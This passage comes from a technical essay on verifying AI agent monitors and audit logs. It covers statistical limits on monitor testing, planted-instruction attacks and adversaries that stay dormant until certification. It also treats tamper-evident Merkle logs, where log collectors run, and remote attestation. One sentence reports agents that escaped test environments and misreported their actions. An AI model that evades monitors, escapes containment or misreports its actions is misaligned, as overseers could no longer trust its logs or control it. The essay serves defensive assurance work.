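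The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Harmful actions tested, with no misses | Highest miss rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |
| About 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| About 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

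The largest of the eight test suites that the paper reviewed has 2,100 prompts, so even a perfect score on it could not establish a miss rate below 1 in 1,000. A single miss would raise the number of trials the auditor needs to establish a bound of 1 in 10,000 to about 47,000.

Only harmful actions count towards these totals, because the miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the monitor fails to flag. Real ones are hard to collect, since an agent has to attempt something dangerous and somebody has to notice, which is why Anthropic had only 52. With a sample this small, a measured miss rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate between about 8% and 30%. Developers can generate thousands of artificial cases instead, but these may differ from those the monitor will check in use.

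A low miss rate per action can still add up to many failures. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which discusses when to let agents act without approval, calculates that a failure rate of 0.5% would produce an average of five failures in 1,000 actions and a 99.3% chance of at least one. Even a monitor that missed only 1 in 10,000 harmful actions would have a 63% chance of missing at least one if it faced 10,000 of them.

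Repeating a test doesn't necessarily add independent trials. Anthropic reports that none of 720 planted-instruction attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models running in Auto Mode. The rule of three would put the success rate of such attacks below 0.42%. But the 720 attempts consisted of 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If the ten runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, the test would contain only 72 independent trials, and the bound would be about 4%. The result is also weak evidence about the monitor, because even without it, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models.

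### When the bound no longer applies

The rule of three assumes that the monitor will face the same mix of harmful actions in use as in the test. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) shows how much the mix can matter by testing monitors on three levels of harmful instructions to robots. Four of the monitors flagged 92% to 98% of the instructions at one level but only 0% to 6% at another. An auditor who had tested these four only at the level where they did well would have badly overestimated them.

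A learned monitor can fail on inputs that look much like ones it judges correctly. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested whether guard models respond correctly when the operation stays the same but the authorisation changes. Three models judged both versions correctly in 4, 23 and 20 of 24 pairs. A company that changed who may approve deployments could therefore make its old test results obsolete without changing the monitor or the agent.

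The company can watch for some of these changes. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) suggests checking whether a learned system's inputs still match the conditions it was trained on. Such checks are less useful against an adversary who stays within those conditions until the audit is over.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, analysed this case mathematically. The adversary does nothing during testing, so the system behaves exactly as it would without an attack. Once the system has its certificate, the adversary becomes active. Suppose the certificate permits H further actions without inspection, and a system that nobody is attacking has at least a 1 − γ chance of earning one. Let p be the normal failure rate and v the failure rate under attack. The adversary can then cause, on average, at least

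H(v − p)(1 − γ)

extra failures. With H = 10,000, p = 0.01%, v = 5% and γ = 5%, that is about 470. The number of tests doesn't appear in the formula, so running 30,000 instead of 3,000 would not reduce the damage if the other quantities stayed the same. The adversary may be an outsider who can influence what the model reads, so the result does not require the model itself to be deceptive.

Singh's remedy is to keep testing after certification and permanently revoke the certificate if failures become too frequent. In an experiment where the adversary knew the revocation rule, this reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 tasks, although the agent also carried out fewer tasks. Singh assumes that something trustworthy records each failure. A learned monitor cannot keep this record itself, because it would have to detect the harmful actions it missed. The company would need another source,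 such as engineers reviewing a random sample of the actions the monitor allowed.

### Limiting the damage from the monitor's errors

Since neither reading nor testing can rule out serious errors, designers try to limit the damage they can cause. The main choice is how much power to give the monitor.

| What the monitor can do | If it misses a harmful action | If it objects to a harmless action |
|---|---|---|
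| Release an action by itself | The action goes ahead, whatever the rules say | The action does not go ahead |
| Only block actions that the policy engine allows | The action goes ahead, but only if the rules permit it | The action does not go ahead |
| Only alert an engineer | The action goes ahead unnoticed | The engineer loses some time |
| Release an action only if an independent check agrees | The action goes ahead only if the other check fails too | The action does not go ahead |

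The second arrangement, in which the monitor can only add restrictions, is a good default. Both the policy engine and the monitor must then approve an action, so no error by the monitor can permit what the rules forbid. If the monitor cannot alter the rules or the proxy, the company could give it this power without adding it to the trusted base for the claim about destinations. The monitor would still be in the base for a claim that the agent never deletes work against the user's wishes. It could also stop legitimate work, as Zanolini's small models did when planted notes led them to block correct payments.

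Auto Mode partly follows this pattern, since the user's rules apply before the model judges an action. Anthropic has also added "hard denies", which are categories of action that the monitor is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. These are weaker than rules in a policy engine because the model still has to recognise that an action belongs to one of the categories.

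Designers can also place the learned monitor outside the core that enforces the rules, as *Right to History* does with every language model. This works for claims about what the agent did or whether it stayed within set boundaries, which can be checked without judging meaning.

Language models are harder to keep out of the trusted base when a system's claims are broader. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, describe an operating system that controls agents' identity, inputs, memory and actions. Their formal list of trusted components includes the kernel, three adapters that connect it to the agent, a registry of agents, part of the host's operating system and the cryptography, but no language model. They later acknowledge that the trusted base also contains two language models. One screens incoming text for attempts to manipulate the agent, and the other judges whether an action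 fits the user's goal when the fixed rules don't settle the question. Zou and colleagues add that the base is large, that they have not minimised it, and that nobody has yet measured how well the two models resist attack.

Zou and colleagues argue that AgentKernel's security does not degrade when a model makes a mistake, because fixed rules come first and the host's kernel stops any tool that exceeds its list of permitted operations. This is true of the outer limit on what a tool may do, which is set by signed permissions. But the second model can help determine the shorter list for a particular action. If it wrongly approves an operation within the outer limit, the kernel will enforce a list that is too generous. Zou and colleagues ask whether they could remove this model if the fixed rules were expressive enough. Removing it would shrink the trusted base in a way that switching to a smaller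 model would not.

The remaining approach is to back the monitor with a deterministic check that uses different information. Christodorescu and colleagues think that building provable defences on a probabilistic base alone is "perhaps impossible", and recommend adding signals from outside the model. They cite SkillFence, which uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant's misunderstandings. A second learned monitor may add much less. Two monitors that each miss 1% of harmful actions will both miss 0.01% of them if their errors are independent, but 1% if they make the same errors.

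Zanolini measured how errors coincided among twelve small models, which checked payments against three sources of evidence. When a model reliably approved a fraud, the cause was a corrupted source, and only models that read that source made the mistake. Zanolini therefore required approval from models that had read at least two sources. This rule was as safe as the best rule that only counted votes, and it blocked 0.9% of correct payments rather than 7.4%.

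No voting rule can be both safe and useful if every monitor belongs to A, a set that an attacker can fool into approving a bad payment, or to R, a set that an attacker can fool into rejecting a good one. When the monitors in R reject a good payment, the only approvals come from monitors in A, and an attack on a bad payment could produce the same approvals. One attack put the twelve models in this position. Adding a rule engine that compared the payment's details with the records solved the problem for every attack Zanolini had measured, because planted text can't influence the engine.

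Payments suit this method because companies already keep independent records of what they owe and to whom. Users of coding agents rarely keep such a record of which branches they want to delete. The company could require them to list the branches in a separate form that the agent cannot edit. The policy engine could then compare the agent's command with the list, and the deletion would no longer depend on the learned monitor's judgement.

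## What has to be trusted before a log counts as evidence?

Singh's scheme for revoking a learned monitor's certificate needs a trustworthy record of failures, and so does every record audit. Suppose a customer suspects that the company's coding agent sent her data to an outside site in March, and the company shows her auditor a log with no such request in it. The log is good evidence only if it has four properties:

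- truth: each entry correctly described the request when the collector, the program that creates the entries, wrote it
- completeness: no request left without an entry
- integrity: nobody has altered or deleted an entry since
- a single view: the auditor is reading the same log as everybody else.

Cryptography can largely secure a log's integrity and, with some outside help, the single view. It can't secure truth or completeness on its own, because it protects false entries as well as true ones and can't protect entries the collector never wrote. When one wrong setting at Anthropic switched off both a filter and the logging of what the filter flagged, a tamper-evident log would still have passed every check.

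### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. PunkGo uses SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so a hash can serve as a fingerprint of the data.

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. The collector hashes each entry eᵢ together with the hash before it:

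hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), where ‖ means "followed by".

Suppose the auditor saves the latest hash on Monday, when the log has 1,000 entries. If somebody edits entry 400 on Tuesday, h₄₀₀ changes, and so does every hash after it, so h₁₀₀₀ no longer matches her saved copy. Without that copy, she couldn't detect the edit if whoever made it also recomputed the rest of the chain.

Chains are slow to check. To confirm that entry 400 belongs to a log of a million entries, the auditor has to recompute every link from there to the end, so the company must give her the 999,600 entries that follow. Many of these may be confidential and irrelevant to her question.

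In 2009, Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, described a faster method for a logger that nobody trusts. Auditors challenge the logger to prove that a particular event is still in the log and that the log today is consistent with the log they saw before. The method uses a Merkle tree, a structure named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. In the version that PunkGo uses, a log with four entries works like this:

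1. The collector hashes each entry separately: a = H(0 ‖ e₁), b = H(0 ‖ e₂), c = H(0 ‖ e₃) and d = H(0 ‖ e₄).
2. It hashes the results in pairs: p = H(1 ‖ a ‖ b) and q = H(1 ‖ c ‖ d).
3. It hashes those two together to get the root, r = H(1 ‖ p ‖ q).

The 0 and 1 distinguish entries from pairs, so that nobody can pass one off as the other. The auditor saves only the root.

To prove that e₃ is in the log, the company sends the auditor the entry with d and p. She computes c from the entry, then q from c and d, then the root from p and q. If the result equals the root she saved earlier, the log contained exactly this entry at that time. This is an inclusion proof, and it doesn't require the company to show her the other three entries.

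Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels of pairs holds 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so the company can use 20 hashes to prove that the log contains a particular entry. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 640 bytes.

A short proof can still be slow to generate. *Right to History* reports that an inclusion proof for a log of 10,000 entries contains only 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, but PunkGo takes about 19 milliseconds to generate it because it first loads every hash in the tree. A test with 100,000 entries proved impractical. The delay comes from this implementation rather than from Merkle trees, since Crosby and Wallach reported handling more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits per second with them in 2009.

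A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose two more entries arrive, and the hash of the new pair is s. The new root is r′ = H(1 ‖ r ‖ s). The company sends s, and the auditor combines it with the old root r she saved. If she gets r′, the new log begins with the same four entries in the same order. The proof needs a few more hashes when the old log's length isn't a power of two, but it stays short.

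### What the mathematics removes from the trusted base

The log collector and its storage share a row in the table of the company's components, but a Merkle tree reduces how much the storage has to be trusted. The disks, the backups and the people who manage them can still damage the log, but they can't change an entry that a saved root covers without causing a proof to fail. *Right to History* reports a test of PunkGo in which the third of five events was edited directly in the database, bypassing the program. The event no longer matched its hash, and the inclusion proof failed.

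The storage remains in the trusted computing base for the claim that the log will be available when needed. If an administrator deletes every entry, an auditor who still has the root can tell that evidence is missing, but not what it was.

Entries are also unprotected until someone outside the company's control holds a root that covers them. If the company gives the auditor a root once an hour, an intruder who takes over the collector can rewrite up to an hour of entries undetected. Crosby and Wallach therefore promise only that events recorded before the logger was compromised remain tamper-evident, and they assume that the clients sending events are honest.

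PunkGo has no such outside party yet. Someone with full administrative rights on the machine can stop PunkGo, edit the storage and rebuild the whole tree. *Right to History* excludes this attack from the design's threat model.

### What witnesses add

A log can pass all these checks and still mislead the auditor if the company keeps two versions, one for its engineers that includes the request from March and one for the auditor that omits it. Each version is consistent with its own earlier roots, so the auditor can discover the deception only by comparing her root with somebody else's.

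A witness is an outside party that makes this comparison routinely. It stores the last root it signed for each log. When the company presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the root only if the proof is valid. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

Suppose there are n witnesses and readers accept a root only if at least k of them have signed it. Any two groups of k witnesses share at least 2k − n members, so readers would accept two conflicting roots only if at least that many witnesses signed both, which an honest witness never does. With five witnesses and four required signatures, at least three witnesses would have to cheat. If readers required only three signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough.

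Witnesses join the trusted base for the guarantee that everyone sees the same log, but only as a group, like a proxy and a firewall that enforce the same list. Each witness needs little code and receives only roots and proofs, so the company doesn't have to reveal its entries to outsiders. But a witness can't check whether entries are true, and would sign the root of a log full of false entries as long as the log grew consistently.

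### Making the entry a condition of the action

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to verify websites' identities, suggests a way to deal with missing entries. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling explain in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that anyone can use the logs to spot suspicious certificates, and anyone can audit the logs. An authority that has issued a certificate improperly has a reason to keep it out of the logs, so the plan is for browsers and other clients to refuse any certificate that isn't in one. This would effectively force authorities to log every certificate they issue.

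The company can apply the same principle by having its proxy forward a request only after the collector confirms it has stored the entry. The isolation around the agent still has to be trusted, but a crashed collector would now stop requests instead of letting them through unrecorded. The disadvantage is that the agent can't reach the code server while logging is down.

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, turn this principle into a design for agents. A planner, which may be a language model, proposes an action, and a gateway allows or denies it. Only a component called the effector holds the credentials to carry out actions, and it must obtain a sealed receipt from a recorder before it makes any lasting change. Rhodes and Kang prove that every lasting change has a log entry, provided that no other credentials can make such changes and nobody has stolen the recorder's signing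 key.

The proof replaces a vague assumption of completeness with specific ones about credentials, which an auditor can investigate. It doesn't make completeness a matter of cryptography. Rhodes and Kang's bound on the chance that an apparently valid record hides a violation is, roughly,

chance of breaking the signatures or hashes + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃.

Here ε₁ is the chance that an action takes effect without an entry, ε₂ the chance that an action depends on an input nobody recorded, and ε₃ the chance that the recorder's clock runs backwards. The bound's first term is negligible with good cryptography, but ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ depend on how well a company runs the system, and the paper gives no values for them. If a leaked password creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unrecorded action, the bound can't be better than one in a thousand, however strong the hashes are.

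Rhodes and Kang also tested a prototype with 10,000 altered records and 10,000 records of actions that had skipped the gateway. Their validator rejected every one. They say this confirms the mechanism but doesn't measure security. They are right, because the validator can only check records and would miss an action that left none.

The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run. This raised the time for a single small action by 66%, from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds, but raised the time for a batch of 50 parallel actions by only 4.4%. The delay would matter little for an agent that waits seconds for a language model to respond.

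The company can also look for missing entries by comparing the proxy's log with records kept at the destination. Its code server keeps its own list of the requests it receives, and any request on that list but not in the proxy's log is a missing entry. This works only for destinations that share their records, and an agent with a secret way around the proxy would probably send data to one that doesn't.

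### Where the collector runs

The collector has to be trusted to record events accurately and completely wherever it runs, but its position determines what it can observe and who can interfere with it.

The easiest place to put a collector is inside the agent's own program, where it can record each tool call with its full meaning. But an agent that takes over the program also controls the log. NVIDIA (2026) notes that some agents that recently escaped test environments misreported what they had done.

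PunkGo has part of this weakness, although its recorder is a separate program, which is called a kernel but runs as an ordinary process on top of the operating system. An agent runs each command itself, then submits hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks the format of this report but not its accuracy. *Right to History* acknowledges that the log records what agents claim to have done, and compares this to Certificate Transparency, whose logs don't verify that a certificate's contents are correct. Such a log can establish who claimed what and when, but it can't show the customer's auditor that nothing was sent in March, because an agent could have sent the data without reporting it.

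PunkGo also doesn't log the actions it rejects. In one test, it logged all 15 permitted actions and none of the five that were out of bounds. Its log therefore lacks the failed attempts that an Orange Book audit trail would include, and these can reveal an attack. *Right to History* argues that repeated attempts use up an agent's budget, but it also says that PunkGo checks the boundaries before deducting anything from that budget. The paper does mention that users could have rejections logged as an optional extension.

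A collector in the operating system's kernel observes what programs do rather than what they report. Two common ways to build one on Linux are the audit framework auditd and small kernel programs called eBPF programs. Both record system calls, so the semantic gap limits what their entries can show. *Right to History* adds that auditd keeps plain text files, which an administrator can edit without leaving a trace. It suggests comparing agents' reports with system calls to catch false reports, but says that matching the two is itself a research problem.

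Both kinds of collector require trust in whoever runs the machine. A confidential virtual machine addresses this by having the processor protect its memory from the host's operator. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, which runs many agents and the software that supervises them inside one such machine. The agents have no network access of their own. Every message to a tool, a model or another agent passes through an orchestrator, which applies a policy and logs the message and the decision. The log therefore doesn't depend on what the agents report, though it can't show what an outside tool did after receiving a message. Omega also uses a counter that only goes up to detect whether the operator has replaced its stored data with an old copy.

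Omega's design puts the agents at a lower hardware privilege level than the orchestrator, so that a hijacked agent can't reach the log. The prototype that Bodea and colleagues tested lacked this separation and ran without the trusted start-up procedure. They estimate from a separate measurement that the separation would add at most 0.03% to running time. That may well be accurate, but nobody has yet shown that the isolation holds. Their formal proof covers the protocol that convinces a user that a copy of Omega is genuine, but not the logging code.

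The collector can also run on separate hardware. Sentry, which NVIDIA announced in September 2026, runs on BlueField-4, a network card with its own processors. According to NVIDIA (2026), the card sits on the only path between the agent's machine and the model, so Sentry can inspect each exchange without relying on the agent. Sentry also reads parts of the host's memory. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026), a guide for the previous generation of the card, lists what reading memory can reveal, including new processes, network connections and the hashes of running programs.

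If an agent took over the whole host, the card should keep recording. But to record processes, it would have to interpret memory that the agent controlled, so that record would be less reliable than its record of network traffic.

NVIDIA describes Sentry's records as tamper-evident. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* uses the similar phrase "tamper-proof telemetry" and gives the reason that agents can't reach the card. Unlike a Merkle tree, this protects the records by keeping the agent away from them. An auditor who suspects the card's owner would also want Merkle roots that the owner can't retract.

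| Where the collector runs | What it observes | What could make the log false or incomplete | Published overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent's program, or fed by it (PunkGo) | Tool calls and results, as the agent reports them | The agent | 0.7 to 1.3 ms per action |
| Operating system kernel (auditd, eBPF) | System calls | A flaw in the kernel, or an administrator | Depends on what it records |
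| Confidential virtual machine (Omega) | Messages to tools, models and other agents | A flaw in the supervising software or the processor | 39.8 ms per policy check, with no separate figure for logging |
| Separate hardware (Sentry) | Traffic to the model, and parts of the host's memory | A flaw in the card's software, or a path around the card | Containment in "milliseconds", with few details |

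Omega's policy check adds less than 2.5% to a typical model request, which takes about 1.67 seconds. Overall, each agent step was on average 7% slower in Omega than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than in containers, mainly because of the protection for the graphics processor. The entry for Sentry reflects HotHardware's remark at the launch that few details were available on what NVIDIA's speed claim meant.

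None of the main descriptions of PunkGo, Omega, Proof of Execution or Sentry states how many lines of code users have to trust. PunkGo's code is public, so anyone can count it, but a full count would also include the operating system underneath. Omega's supervising software includes Linux and an orchestrator written in Python, both inside the protected machine. Sentry includes Envoy (a general-purpose proxy), a policy engine, the memory reader and, optionally, learned models that classify what agents send. Moving a collector away from the agent makes it harder to attack, but the collectors in Omega and Sentry are still not small.

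Omega's users no longer have to trust the cloud company with their data, but they have to trust AMD and NVIDIA, which make the processors Omega runs on. Sentry currently works only on NVIDIA's servers, and Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* points out that the same company supplies both the machines that run the agents and the hardware that monitors them. A flaw in technology that both share could defeat the separation between them.

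The company in the running example already has its collector in a reasonable place, on the host and outside the agent's reach. For the claim about requests, the company would probably gain more from sending a root to outside witnesses every minute than from buying special hardware. If it rented its host from a cloud provider it didn't trust, a confidential virtual machine would be worth more.

### Rich logs, privacy and simplicity

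The customer's auditor could not determine from a list of destinations and times whether a permitted request contained her data. For that, the collector has to decrypt the traffic, as Sentry does, and store the contents. The log then contains secrets, and the decryption code and its keys become part of the trusted base.

The Orange Book requires four items in each entry. Rhodes and Kang use 18 fields so that an auditor can replay what happened. A run with eight entries still compresses to about 1.1 KB, so 10,000 runs a day would produce about 330 MB a month. But replay also requires everything the agent read, such as documents and web pages, and Rhodes and Kang expect this to add 10 to 100 times as much. At the upper end, the company would be keeping about 33 GB a month of material it might prefer not to hold.

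An append-only log also conflicts with people's right to have their data erased. *Right to History* proposes encrypting entries with a separate key for each person and destroying the key on request. Because the tree contains hashes of the encrypted text, the proofs still work after the contents are unreadable. PunkGo doesn't do this yet. The trusted base would then include whoever manages the keys, because a forgotten copy of a key would leave the data recoverable and a lost key would destroy evidence.

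Storing only hashes of sensitive contents is simpler, and the company can produce the originals if a dispute arises. But somebody who suspects that an entry contains a certain phone number can hash that number and compare the two hashes. Adding a secret random value to the contents before hashing prevents this.

How much to record depends on the claim the log has to support. To show that no request went to an unapproved site, the company needs only the destination, the time and the decision for each request, which a short collector can record without decrypting the contents. The company could keep the full contents in a separate store and delete them after a few weeks, while their hashes stay in the log. An auditor who arrived after the deletion could still check where requests went, but not what they contained.

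### What the law asks of a log

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring or for deciding who gets credit. According to *Right to History*, Article 12 says these systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events", and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. An ordinary coding agent would probably not count as high-risk.

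The two articles require records to exist but don't require proof that the records are intact. They don't mention hashes, witnesses or any other tamper evidence, so a text file that the provider's administrators can edit could satisfy their wording. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. That gives providers a reason to protect logs from outsiders, but it does little to help an auditor who suspects the provider of altering them.

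Some industry-specific rules do concern integrity. Rhodes and Kang list the integrity of books and records among the duties of American brokers. In December 2025, FINRA, which regulates those brokers, added a section on generative AI to its annual oversight report. The section covers supervision and recordkeeping for agents.

*Right to History* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin to apply, which is the date the Act originally set. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those duties until no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A provider should check the Act's current text for its type of system before relying on the 2026 date.

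## How can an outsider check which code is running?

The customer's auditor could read all 500 lines of the company's proxy, find no way around it, and still not know whether the company runs that code. Unmitigated Risk argues that without proof of which code is running, a small trusted base is no better than a large one, because an attacker who replaces a small signing service with a look-alike gets the same access with less effort. The auditor also has to allow for the possibility that the company makes the same swap itself.

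The proof she needs is a chain with six links:

1. The company publishes the proxy's source code.
2. The build is reproducible, so anyone can regenerate the identical binary from that source.
3. The company enters the binary's hash in a public log of releases.
4. When the server starts, it records a hash of each piece of software before running it. This is called measured boot.
5. The processor signs a report of what it recorded, which is the attestation.
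6. The auditor's own software, the verifier, checks the signature and looks for the recorded hash in the log.

### From source code to binary

Processors run binaries, and a binary can differ from its published source. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* that a single changed instruction in one program could be enough to create a backdoor. With a reproducible build, the auditor compiles the source herself and compares hashes. Small differences in the build can change the hash, so developers have to fix the exact version of every library, tool and script. A build that writes the current time into the binary also produces a different hash on every attempt.

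Few projects manage this completely, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a post from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A common substitute is a build service such as GitHub Actions, which signs a statement that it built a particular binary from particular source code. The build service then becomes part of the trusted computing base.

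A reproducible build doesn't remove the compiler from the trusted computing base, because everyone who uses the same corrupted compiler will get the same corrupted binary. Anderson had worried about compilers in 1972, and in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, described a compiler that added a backdoor whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords. A reader of the compiler's source would have noticed this, so Thompson also made the compiler recognise its own source and add both tricks to any new compiler it produced. He could then delete the tricks from the source. The corrupt compiler would still add them to every compiler it built from the clean source, and nobody could discover this by reading source code.

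David A. Wheeler developed the standard reply, diverse double-compiling. Suppose the auditor suspects compiler A and has its source code and an unrelated compiler, T.

1. She compiles A's source with T. The result, A₁, should behave as A's source describes, although its instructions differ from A's because T generated them.
2. She compiles A's source again, this time with A₁, to get A₂.
3. She compares A₂ with the binary that A produces from its own source.

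If A has not been tampered with, the two binaries should be identical to the last bit, because two compilers that behave the same way have compiled the same source. The method requires compilers that always give the same output for the same input. T can be slow and even flawed, as long as it compiles A's source correctly and doesn't contain the same trick. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, in his 2009 dissertation.

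A successful comparison shows that A matches its source code. Somebody still has to read that source, which for GCC is millions of lines long.

### From the release log to the signed report

If the release log is well built, as a Merkle tree with outside witnesses, it stops the company from quietly giving one customer a special version, but not from publishing a harmful one. Hess and colleagues describe the standard for the system they examined as "eventual transparency", which tolerates malicious code in a release if somebody is likely to find it eventually. The log therefore deters insiders only if outsiders inspect the releases.

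Measured boot works like the hash chain of a log. A computer starts in stages, with the firmware loading a small program called the bootloader, which loads the operating system's kernel, which starts everything else. Each stage hashes the next one before handing over control, and the hardware combines the new hash with the value it already holds:

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ)), where cᵢ is the i-th component to load.

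Software can add to this value but can't reset it without restarting the machine. If the company changes the bootloader, the final value changes too, even if everything loaded after it stays the same. Nothing measures the first program, which the manufacturer puts in the chip, so the auditor has to trust it. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor measures what it first loads into the virtual machine's memory, so the auditor can leave the host's operating system out of the chain of measurements.

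The processor then signs the final value with a key that its manufacturer has certified. The auditor's verifier should check four things:

- The signature leads back to the manufacturer's root key.
- The report contains a random number that the verifier has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
- The processor's firmware is a version without known flaws.
- The measurement matches a release in the public log.

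| Link | What it establishes | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published source | What the program should do | Her own reading, or somebody else's |
| Reproducible build | The binary came from that source | The compiler and the other build tools |
| Release log | Everyone sees the same releases | The witnesses, as a group |
| Measured boot | Which software started | The chip's first program, and that the measurement left nothing out |
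| Attestation | A genuine chip made the report | The manufacturer's design and its keys |
| Verifier's check | The other links fit together | The verifier's code and settings |

The measurement describes the software at start-up and doesn't change if an intruder later takes over the running kernel. Unmitigated Risk recommends a fresh attestation for every important operation and describes a certificate authority that works this way. Each report includes a hash of the certificate that the authority is signing, which ties that certificate to particular software. But the measurement in each report still dates from start-up, so a later takeover could go unnoticed.

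Even an unbroken chain for the proxy would not establish the company's claim that no request reaches an unapproved destination, because it wouldn't show that the agent's traffic goes through the proxy. To check that, the auditor would also need measurements of the hypervisor, the host kernel and the sandbox runtime. Measured boot can cover all three, so she could reliably identify the code, but it runs to millions of lines that she has no time to read.

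### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, is the best-known system with most of this chain in place. Apple records every production release in a public log, and a user's device sends data only to servers whose attested measurement matches an entry in the log. The verifier therefore runs on every user's device, so checks don't depend on an auditor's occasional visit.

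Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains how outsiders can download the binaries of each release, check that the log is consistent and start a release in a virtual machine on a Mac. The virtual machine runs the server software with only minor changes. But Apple has published source code for only some components. For most of the system, researchers can't read the source or check that the binaries were built from it, so they have to study the compiled code, which takes much longer.

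On Apple's own servers, Apple makes the processor, the server software and the device that checks both. In June 2026 it extended the system to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the servers there use Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics processors and Google's Titan security chip. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so one dishonest or careless vendor should not be enough to forge a report. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system.

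Designers of confidential computing usually try to keep the host's operating system out of the trusted base. Apple includes it, along with everything else from the firmware to the application, because it doesn't want to rely on the hardware's isolation alone. A hostile host may learn secrets through side channels, such as how long an operation takes or which parts of memory it uses. Apple promises to open the whole base to inspection, and Google Cloud describes an open-source host stack that the two companies built together for this purpose. Including the host makes the declared base larger, but also a more realistic account of what users rely on.

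Some of these protections were promises when Apple announced them. Apple said the Google servers would move towards the full set during a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple's own servers would keep running in parallel, and that an updated security guide and details of the research programme would follow later in the year.

Apple's openness to researchers has already led to the discovery of one serious flaw. Apple paid Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, $150,000 for finding it, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). Amir's *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (2026) reports that the flaw let an attacker write files with the highest privileges and redirect the system's telemetry, the operating data that servers send out. Attestation doesn't protect against such a flaw in approved software, because the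 flawed release is exactly what the manufacturer published and therefore passes every check.

Apple also hires auditors to examine what outsiders can't check remotely. It commissioned an independent examination of its controls over the system that prepares servers for Private Cloud Compute. Google relied on an auditor for more of the checking when it launched a similar service, Private AI Compute. An outside firm had validated the design, and users of the first release had to rely on that firm's assessment because Google had only promised ways for others to verify the system later.

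### The audit of WhatsApp's private AI processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them. To offer AI summaries of those messages, Meta built a service that processes them inside confidential virtual machines, on AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics processors. Before the launch, Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to look for ways its own staff could access the messages.

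Hess and colleagues, a team of six consultants, carried out the review in February 2025. It took 12 engineer-weeks: two on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the application code. The team had all of Meta's source code and access to working machines. They did not test physical attacks or examine the firmware and drivers from AMD and NVIDIA, so the audit left out some of the most critical parts of the trusted base.

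They reported 28 issues and rated eight as high severity, four as medium, four as low and 12 as informational. All eight high-severity issues were weaknesses in the chain that was supposed to prove which code was running.

| Link | High-severity finding | Status after the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Outsiders could not regenerate the virtual machine images from source | Partly resolved |
| Release log | The app could accept software listed only in an unmonitored test log | Resolved |
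| Measurement | The virtual machine loaded settings that the measurement did not cover | Resolved |
| Measurement | It also loaded unmeasured tables describing the hardware | Resolved |
| Attestation | It did not check the graphics processors' attestations | Resolved |
| Verifier | The app accepted old attestations | Resolved |
| Verifier | The app relied on the firmware's own report of its patch level | Resolved |
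| Verifier | The app accepted any genuine AMD processor, not just Meta's | Partly resolved |

The two measurement failures show most clearly why measurements must be complete. In both, someone who controlled the host could have changed how the virtual machine behaved and run their own code inside it, next to users' messages. The attestation would still have passed because the software it covered was unmodified. Meta now restricts what the settings may contain and includes a hash of the hardware tables in the measurement. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) gives the general rule that a system must either measure every piece of data it loads or treat it as potentially hostile.

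Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, follows this rule by including its configuration file in what the processor measures. According to Gloria Z, a small program runs first, enforces the file's requirements, collects attestations from the graphics processors and adds the results to the signed report.

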